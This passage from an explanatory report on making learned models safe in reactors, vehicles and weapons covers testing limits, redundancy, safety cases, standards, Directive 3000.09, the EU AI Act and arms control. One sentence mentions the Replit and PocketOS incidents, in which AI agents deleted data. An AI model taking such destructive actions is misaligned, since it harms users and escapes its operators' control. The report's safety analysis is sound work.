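| Cutoffs | Joint failures per million demands, all independent | Joint failures per million demands, 5% with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50 |

Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from 5 to 1 per cent would help much more. Two cutoffs would then fail together about 11 times in a million. The company could get there by using different types of thermometer and having different people calibrate them. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities, get a tiny result and then ignore the risk. The 5 per cent figure is also hard to check, because a plant's safeguards may never be needed often enough for a joint failure to show up.

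Two copies of one learned model can have close to 100 per cent of their mistakes in common, because they do the same calculation when given the same input. The second copy protects against a broken computer but not against a wrong classification. Two cameras with slightly different views may sometimes lead the copies to different answers, but both can still misclassify a kind of object that was missing from the training data.

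Separately trained models are less likely to fail in the same way if they use different data and sensors. Developers often train on overlapping collections of images, so even models from different companies can share a weakness. A camera model and a radar that only measures distance are more independent, because fog or an unfamiliar paint pattern that causes errors in the camera model will usually not affect the radar.

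The designers also have to decide what happens when two channels disagree. In the reactor, either cutoff can shut down the process on its own, which makes false alarms more common. Air defence is harder because neither firing nor waiting is always safe. Cruz and colleagues identify a case in which one AI system disagrees with another and chooses the wrong action, so an enemy missile gets through.

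### What testing can prove

A test without failures gives an upper limit on how often a system fails. If the system fails at random, at an average rate of r times an hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which falls as r or n increases. Testers can reject a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence if the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is less than 5 per cent. The upper limit is therefore the rate at which e^(−rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n.

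After 1,000 hours without a failure, the testers can therefore claim only that the system fails less than about three times per 1,000 hours. One failure during the test would raise that limit to about 4.7 per 1,000 hours. The same rule applies to separate trials. Before Auto GCAS entered service, the air force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By itself, this result supports a failure rate of at most about one in 560 recoveries.

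Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment that people's safety depends on, require much lower rates. The most general one, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. The table gives the highest rate of dangerous failures that each level allows for a function in continuous use, and the amount of failure-free testing needed to support that rate. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is stricter still, at one per billion flight hours.

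| Requirement | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

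A thousand copies running in parallel could collect the hours needed for level 2 in about four months, provided that together they encountered the full variety of conditions the system will face.

Updates can make even that impossible. If the company replaces its model every three months, each version accumulates only about 2.2 million hours before the count restarts. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function and keep the older evidence for the rest. Retraining can alter a learned model's behaviour anywhere, so keeping the old results is much harder to justify.

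The rule also assumes that testers sample the conditions of real use, but an enemy will look for rare conditions. If a certain paint pattern makes a detector fail and appears in one ordinary scene in a million, random testing will probably miss it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers searched for disturbances that would make a trained agent fail and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed.

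Militaries should do such searches, but a search that finds nothing cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either, because the testers did not choose conditions at random. It shows only that they found no weakness with the time and methods they had.

Testing alone could never show that a system meets the stricter levels, so engineers also review the design and prove parts of it correct. This works for a cutoff with a few lines of code, but a large learned model has little design to review. Engineers therefore depend more on tests for such a model, even at the levels where tests are weakest.

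### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A model should hand over control when conditions fall outside its operating envelope. Some limits are easy to check, such as a maximum wind speed for a drone. For images, engineers can measure how much a new image differs from the training images, or compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a component report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high or its observations contradict one another, instead of presenting its best guess as fact.

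This would have been useful in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of what was in the road. A report of "unknown, moving towards the lane" would have been enough reason to slow down.

Zheng and colleagues' recommendation is well reasoned, but it comes from a research agenda and does not establish how many accidents such detectors would prevent. They accept that a monitor cannot check properties that depend on hidden physical states or future events. At Moerdijk, no sensor measured the catalyst's changed composition. A detector that compared the readings with those from past restarts might have flagged the unusual rise in temperature, but only after the dangerous reaction had begun.

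The main objection is that developers can test the detector, like the model it guards, only on unfamiliar conditions they have thought of. It may also flag harmless novelties, such as a new style of bus shelter, and accept a dangerous scene that looks ordinary. Engineers can make false alarms less harmful by keeping the response mild, so that an alarm slows a car down instead of stopping it in traffic. Missed dangers still require a separate limit that does not depend on recognising anything.

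### Staged deployment

Developers can limit the harm from flaws they have missed by starting with a few units under restricted conditions and expanding only if the results are good. Auto GCAS was introduced in stages, which gave its developers experience before they put more pilots at risk. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight tests on one F-16 began in 2009. The system entered service on F-16s in late 2014, and the F-35 programme completed its own flight tests in 2018 before planning to field it.

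A short stage can prove little about how often a system fails. ENEOS tested its learned controller on a distillation column for 35 days, or 840 hours. By the rule of 3/n, even a trial of that length with no failures would only support the claim that the controller fails at most once every 280 hours on average, or about once every 12 days. The trial could still reveal common faults, but the company needed other reasons to expect that rare ones would not matter.

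The same is true of fleets. If Waymo sent an update to 1 per cent of its cars, they would drive about 40,000 miles a week. A flaw that the whole fleet would encounter in about nine days would take those cars more than two years, on average. Staged deployment is therefore likely to catch an update that frequently makes cars brake for shadows, but it could easily miss a rare flaw like the one in Cruise's cars.

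Early deployment also puts people outside the company at risk, usually without their consent. The woman who died in Tempe was not a participant in Uber's test programme. Early deployment should therefore come after hazard analysis and independent limits, not replace them.

### Safety cases

A safety case connects these methods in a written argument. For the reactor, the main claim could be that the temperature will stay below 200 degrees. One supporting claim would be that the cutoff acts in time, with test records as evidence. Another would be that the cutoff shares no sensor or power supply with the learned model, with the wiring plans as evidence. A reviewer can then check whether the evidence for each claim is good enough.

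Safety cases are most useful for exposing assumptions. Boeing's safety argument for MCAS depended on pilots responding within about four seconds. If that assumption had been a separate claim in a safety case, a reviewer could have asked for the evidence and found a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds.

But a company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found its safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI, where documentation and audits can become rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. A partial remedy is a reviewer who has the authority to reject a safety case and whose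 job includes looking for evidence against its claims.

It is hard to measure how much safety cases reduce accidents, because regulators tend to require them across a whole industry, which leaves no similar group of companies without them for comparison.

The safety argument is harder to complete and goes out of date sooner when a system uses a learned model. It is much easier to support a claim that an independent cutoff will contain the model's mistakes than a claim that the model will almost never make a dangerous one, which would need more testing than anyone can do. Zheng and colleagues add that engineers must update the assumptions about each component whenever the model, its training data or its surroundings change. A company that updates its model monthly will therefore need to know which claims each update affects, or it will soon be relying on an argument about a model it no longer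 uses.

### What the standards require

Standards for AI in safety equipment are still unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It covers three uses of AI. In a reactor, for example, an AI model could decide when to shut the process down, a conventional shutdown system could protect a process that an AI model runs, or engineers could use AI to help design the shutdown system.

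The report also divides AI technology into classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but engineers know which properties the system must have and how to achieve them. For class III, engineers know of no sufficient set of methods.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, a safety integrity level can apply to the computer that runs the software but not to the software itself. A large neural network that nobody can adequately check would therefore not qualify for a safety integrity level by running on very reliable hardware.

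According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 contains requirements for the same three uses, to be combined with the existing safety standards. The part with examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Voting on the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects it to be published in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The 2010 edition remains in force until then.

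Besides covering AI, the new edition will set more detailed requirements for staff competence and for the independence of the people who check safety, according to IEC (2026). The independence requirements address a weakness that the MAX exposed, although the standard does not govern aircraft certification. The IEC has also rewritten its guidance on "proven in use" evidence, which companies draw from a product's past record. For learned models, the important question is how much of that record still counts after an update.

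IEC 61508 requires companies to consider deliberate attacks in the hazard analysis, but it leaves most of the protective measures to separate security standards. This division may work for a factory with a good security team, but it suits weapons poorly because an enemy can make a weapon dangerous by deceiving its sensors, without breaking into any computer.

For the reactor, the draft rules favour the arrangement that is easiest to verify, in which the learned model only runs the process and a conventional cutoff keeps it safe. The company can then assess the cutoff with methods that engineers already understand. If the company wants the model to also decide when to shut the reactor down, it has to show that the model belongs in class I or II, and nobody yet knows how to do that for most large networks.

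## Rules, accident investigation and agreements between states

Standards such as IEC 61508 are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a superior requires people to follow them. A government can impose them on a car company or a chemical plant. Safety rules for weapons are harder to enforce, because the government that would enforce them also buys and uses the weapons, and no outside authority can force a major power to test its drones.

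### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It is internal policy, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

The directive covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. By this definition, a drone instructed to attack the first propane tank it finds is autonomous, even if an operator chose the neighbourhood.

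Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the department's head of research for the first approval and its head of acquisition for the second.

Before development, the officials check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for more input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to bystanders. Before fielding, they need test results from realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch it off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.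 Somebody must also watch for changes in how and where troops use it. This monitoring could have helped at Dhahran, where Patriot batteries ran for days instead of the few hours their designers expected.

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those that do not need the senior review. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that software changes made after the initial tests have not weakened critical safety features. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, so two conscientious officials could reach opposite decisions about the same weapon.

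The directive also requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", its best-known phrase, but the glossary does not define this. A person does not have to approve each target. A commander could exercise the judgment beforehand, by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. Some flexibility is justified, because a ship under missile attack needs a different kind of control from a drone searching a road. But without a definition, testers have no standard for failing a weapon on this requirement. Hawley found the same problem with the "positive human control" that official policy required of Patriot crews.

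### What escapes the senior review

Applied to the kinds of system in the earlier cases, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Kind of system | Comparable case | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for a type of target by itself | The drone in Zaporizhzhia | Yes |
| Drone that homes in on a target an operator has picked | Ordinary Molniya drones | No |
| Supervised system that defends a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed missile attack | Patriot and Aegis | No |
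| Software that finds or ranks targets for a person to approve | Maven | No |

Supervised defences do not need approval from the three senior officials because missiles leave so little time to respond, yet the best documented friendly fire accidents involved systems of this kind. These weapons still have to pass ordinary tests and purchasing reviews.

Decision-support software does not need the senior review, because the directive covers only weapons. Even when a weapon's own software identifies or ranks targets, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so is exempt from the review, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. A senior review of Maven might not have saved the school in Minab, because the error was in a separate database. However, the directive also requires a weapon's data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". If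 that rule had applied to targeting software, officials would have had a reason to ask how old the records were.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. This matters in practice because the definitions determine who reviews what. The military branch that wants a weapon first judges whether it needs the senior review, and a working group of officials advises on request. An updated weapon needs a new review only if it differs "substantially" from the approved version. Engineers who retrain a target detector may change its behaviour a great deal without changing anything that looks substantial on paper.

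Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Either no weapon had met the criteria or each one that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss individual weapons after the 2023 revision. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a list of rejected weapons and their faults. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it has reviewed and rejected without naming them.

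The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. The weapon then no longer needs the senior officials' approval, but the testing rules still apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to report any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The report must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver is expected to last. The public may still never learn of a waiver, because the notices go to the committees.

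### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the military's adoption of AI. It also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI.

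One provision requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it materially without official knowledge and approval. This protects troops from an untested update during an operation. But it also prevents a supplier who discovers a dangerous flaw from correcting every copy overnight, as a robotaxi company can, so officials will need a fast way to approve urgent repairs.

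Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that the US government depends on AI infrastructure it does not own. As a large customer, it can still demand test results before it pays.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hasty revision could weaken the directive's safeguards. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his argument in the letter that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries because of an accident. An enemy would then have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This is a strong reason to test weapons against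 deception, even for someone unconcerned about the other side's civilians.

That same month, a Senate committee approved stricter rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and specify more precisely what "human judgment" means. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. With such records, investigators could have answered many of the questions about the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

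Rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes a government audit that found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed. If both figures are right, stricter rules could lead to more paperwork but no more testing.

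### Rules for civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding, unlike technical standards. Its "high-risk" category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in water, gas or electricity supply, and in products such as machinery. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep logs, show that it is accurate and robust, and report serious incidents. The company must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions that those people should be aware of automation bias.

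The original timetable applied these duties to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. A separate regulation on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, such as a system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near.

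The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An image detector could therefore need documents, logs and human oversight under the Act when it guides a vehicle around a warehouse, but not when it is used in an attack drone. European governments can still impose their own rules on their armies.

In the United States, leading AI companies have instead made voluntary commitments. Those of September 2026 cover internal safety teams and outside auditors.

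What such an audit can establish depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

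Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The MAX shows why financial ties matter, since Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the regulator. The researchers add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so its conclusions should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Even a good audit of a developer could not establish whether a factory had connected the model safely to its valves.

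### Investigating accidents and near misses

Airlines and aircraft makers learn from accidents partly because international rules separate investigation from punishment. The purpose of an official air accident investigation is to prevent the next accident, while courts or employers deal with blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot force anyone to make them.

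Aviation also collects reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA has no power to punish the people who report, which makes honesty less risky. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, but they can reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

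This arrangement has limits, because an investigator's warning helps only if someone with authority acts on it. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, kept flying between its two crashes.

Military inquiries are much less independent. After a serious crash, the American air force typically conducts a confidential safety investigation, so that witnesses can speak freely, and a separate one whose report it can publish. Civil aviation has a similar division, but the air force runs both investigations itself. The Navy released a redacted report on the *Gettysburg* shootdown a year later, and the report on Minab was still unpublished nine months after the strike.

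The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving military AI and autonomous weapons. This may be its most useful provision, because anecdotes about Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft were circulating before 2003, but the army did not change its practice in response. Operators would probably report more if a body outside their chain of command ran the repository, as NASA does for pilots' reports. Allies who fly near the same weapons would also need access to at least part of it.

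Civilian AI has no general equivalent of the NTSB. The board investigated Uber's accident because a car was involved. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became public because customers wrote about them, and no independent body had the authority to demand the logs. If a company suffers a similar loss and keeps quiet, other companies can't learn from it. The European duty to report serious incidents will help with high-risk systems, but a company's report to an authority is much less useful than an independent investigation that others can read.

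### What states can agree on and verify

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017, under a convention that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its latest mandate, which ran to 2026, was to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Even complete success would have produced only a basis for negotiating a treaty. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, and three voted against.

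Verification would be difficult even if states agreed. Fujimoto and Benz identify three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development. AI is digital and does not need the same large, visible infrastructure as a nuclear arsenal. It also changes so fast that an agreement may be out of date before diplomats finish it. Research on the inner workings of neural networks might one day help inspectors, but the methods are not yet reliable enough to provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

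Inspectors could count drones, examine their sensors and explosives, and watch them on a test range, but they could not be sure that drones in use ran the same software. Some drones need no new hardware to attack without an operator's confirmation, so an army could pass an inspection and switch to autonomous attacks the same day. A limit on the number of drones, their flight range or the size of their explosives would be easier to check than a promise about human control. It would also reduce the harm from an accident, whatever the software did.

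Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must help lead arms control because diplomats cannot define or measure these risks alone. Their argument is good for verification, since physicists helped develop the instruments that inspectors used under nuclear treaties. But a reliable test for a dangerous capability will not by itself persuade a government to submit to it. Many experts on the most advanced models also work for companies that sell to the military, so they would have conflicts of interest.

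Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from AI. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Navies have long used such measures. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals, rules for manoeuvring near each other, and regular meetings to discuss incidents. Countries could adopt similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, such as a common signal that no person is aboard. These rules need no inspectors, because each side can see whether the other follows them.

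A hotline could help after an accident if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller must also be convincing, which is difficult if nobody yet knows why an autonomous weapon fired. Countries could agree beforehand on what information to provide in the first hour, such as the weapon's last orders, its position and proof that similar weapons had returned to base. The other side could check some of this with its own radar and satellites.

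Fujimoto and Benz also cite a proposal in which states deter one another from seeking sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. This would not require a treaty, but it could make accidents more dangerous. If a fire or a software failure shut down a large data centre, the owner might mistake the accident for sabotage and retaliate.

### Does competition lead to less testing?

Barkett and colleagues listed competition among the pressures that make caution look like an obstacle, and governments also face competition. Trump's memorandum describes competitors that field autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Russia appears to have tested drones on a Ukrainian city, which supports that description for at least one country. If each side believes the other is skipping tests, each has a reason to skip its own. The proposed cut to the Pentagon's testing office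 is consistent with this, although a budget request alone does not show why the cut was proposed.

Those who want military systems fielded faster reply that people also die because of delays. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the Scud struck, and the system that stops F-16s from hitting the ground worked about two decades before pilots received it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued guidance in November 2026 to shorten its lengthy approvals for weapons that destroy drones. Troops already under drone attack have an obvious interest in getting these weapons soon.

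The two sides differ over how likely a new defence is to have a deadly flaw that testing would catch. Suppose a defence would save 20 lives a year but needs another six months of testing. Waiting would mean 10 deaths that the defence could have prevented. Suppose also that the tests would catch a flaw that, if present, would kill 50 people. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the flaw exists, skipping the tests would cause 15 deaths on average, so waiting is better. At 10 per cent, it would cause five, so fielding the defence at once is better. The break-even point is 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real probability before testing, and officials in a hurry are likely to guess low.

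Supporters of speed also argue that armies will not tolerate unreliable weapons, because they are no use in battle. This is partly true. After Patriot's second friendly fire accident, the air force restricted it so heavily that Hawley thought the system was effectively out of the war. But this incentive works best against faults that are frequent and harm the army itself. It is weaker against rare faults, which may not appear before a major war, and weaker still when the victims are foreign civilians. The people who choose a weapon may also not be the ones who have to use it. American navy crews, for example, were given touch screens although they preferred mechanical throttles.

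### Buying software in smaller steps

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that the military should develop software in short cycles, with operators trying early versions and programmers correcting them before the design is fixed. This might reduce both delay and accidents. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage.

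Directive 3000.09 only partly addresses this. Its first senior review comes before formal development, early enough to change a design, but the directive doesn't require anyone who will operate the weapon to take part. Adding a few experienced operators to that review would take few resources. Operators might have told Patriot's designers that a crew could forget which mode the launchers were in.

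Ding's positive evidence, the 12-hour repair of planning software during the Kabul airlift, shows how useful direct contact between programmers and users can be in an emergency. It is limited evidence for weapons, because users notice quickly when planning software stops working, while a target detector can appear to work normally until it mistakes a bus for a truck. Ding accepts that operators cannot anticipate every situation in which they will use a system. He also expects resistance from established contractors, who profit from long contracts under the old process.

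Short update cycles create a safety problem because each update makes some earlier test results less relevant. The directive calls for repeating tests of critical safety features after each change, with automated tools where feasible. This is practical for a geographic limit or a cap on the number of shots, which engineers can keep separate from the learned model. An army could update maps and screens every week but change the software that selects targets only after a longer series of tests.

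The Pentagon is already moving towards faster purchasing. In September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to deal with an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). New guidance on writing software with AI took effect the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). By December, officials had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Ding's theory predicts fewer accidents if the command saves time by having programmers and operators work together directly, but not if it does so by giving operators untested weapons sooner.
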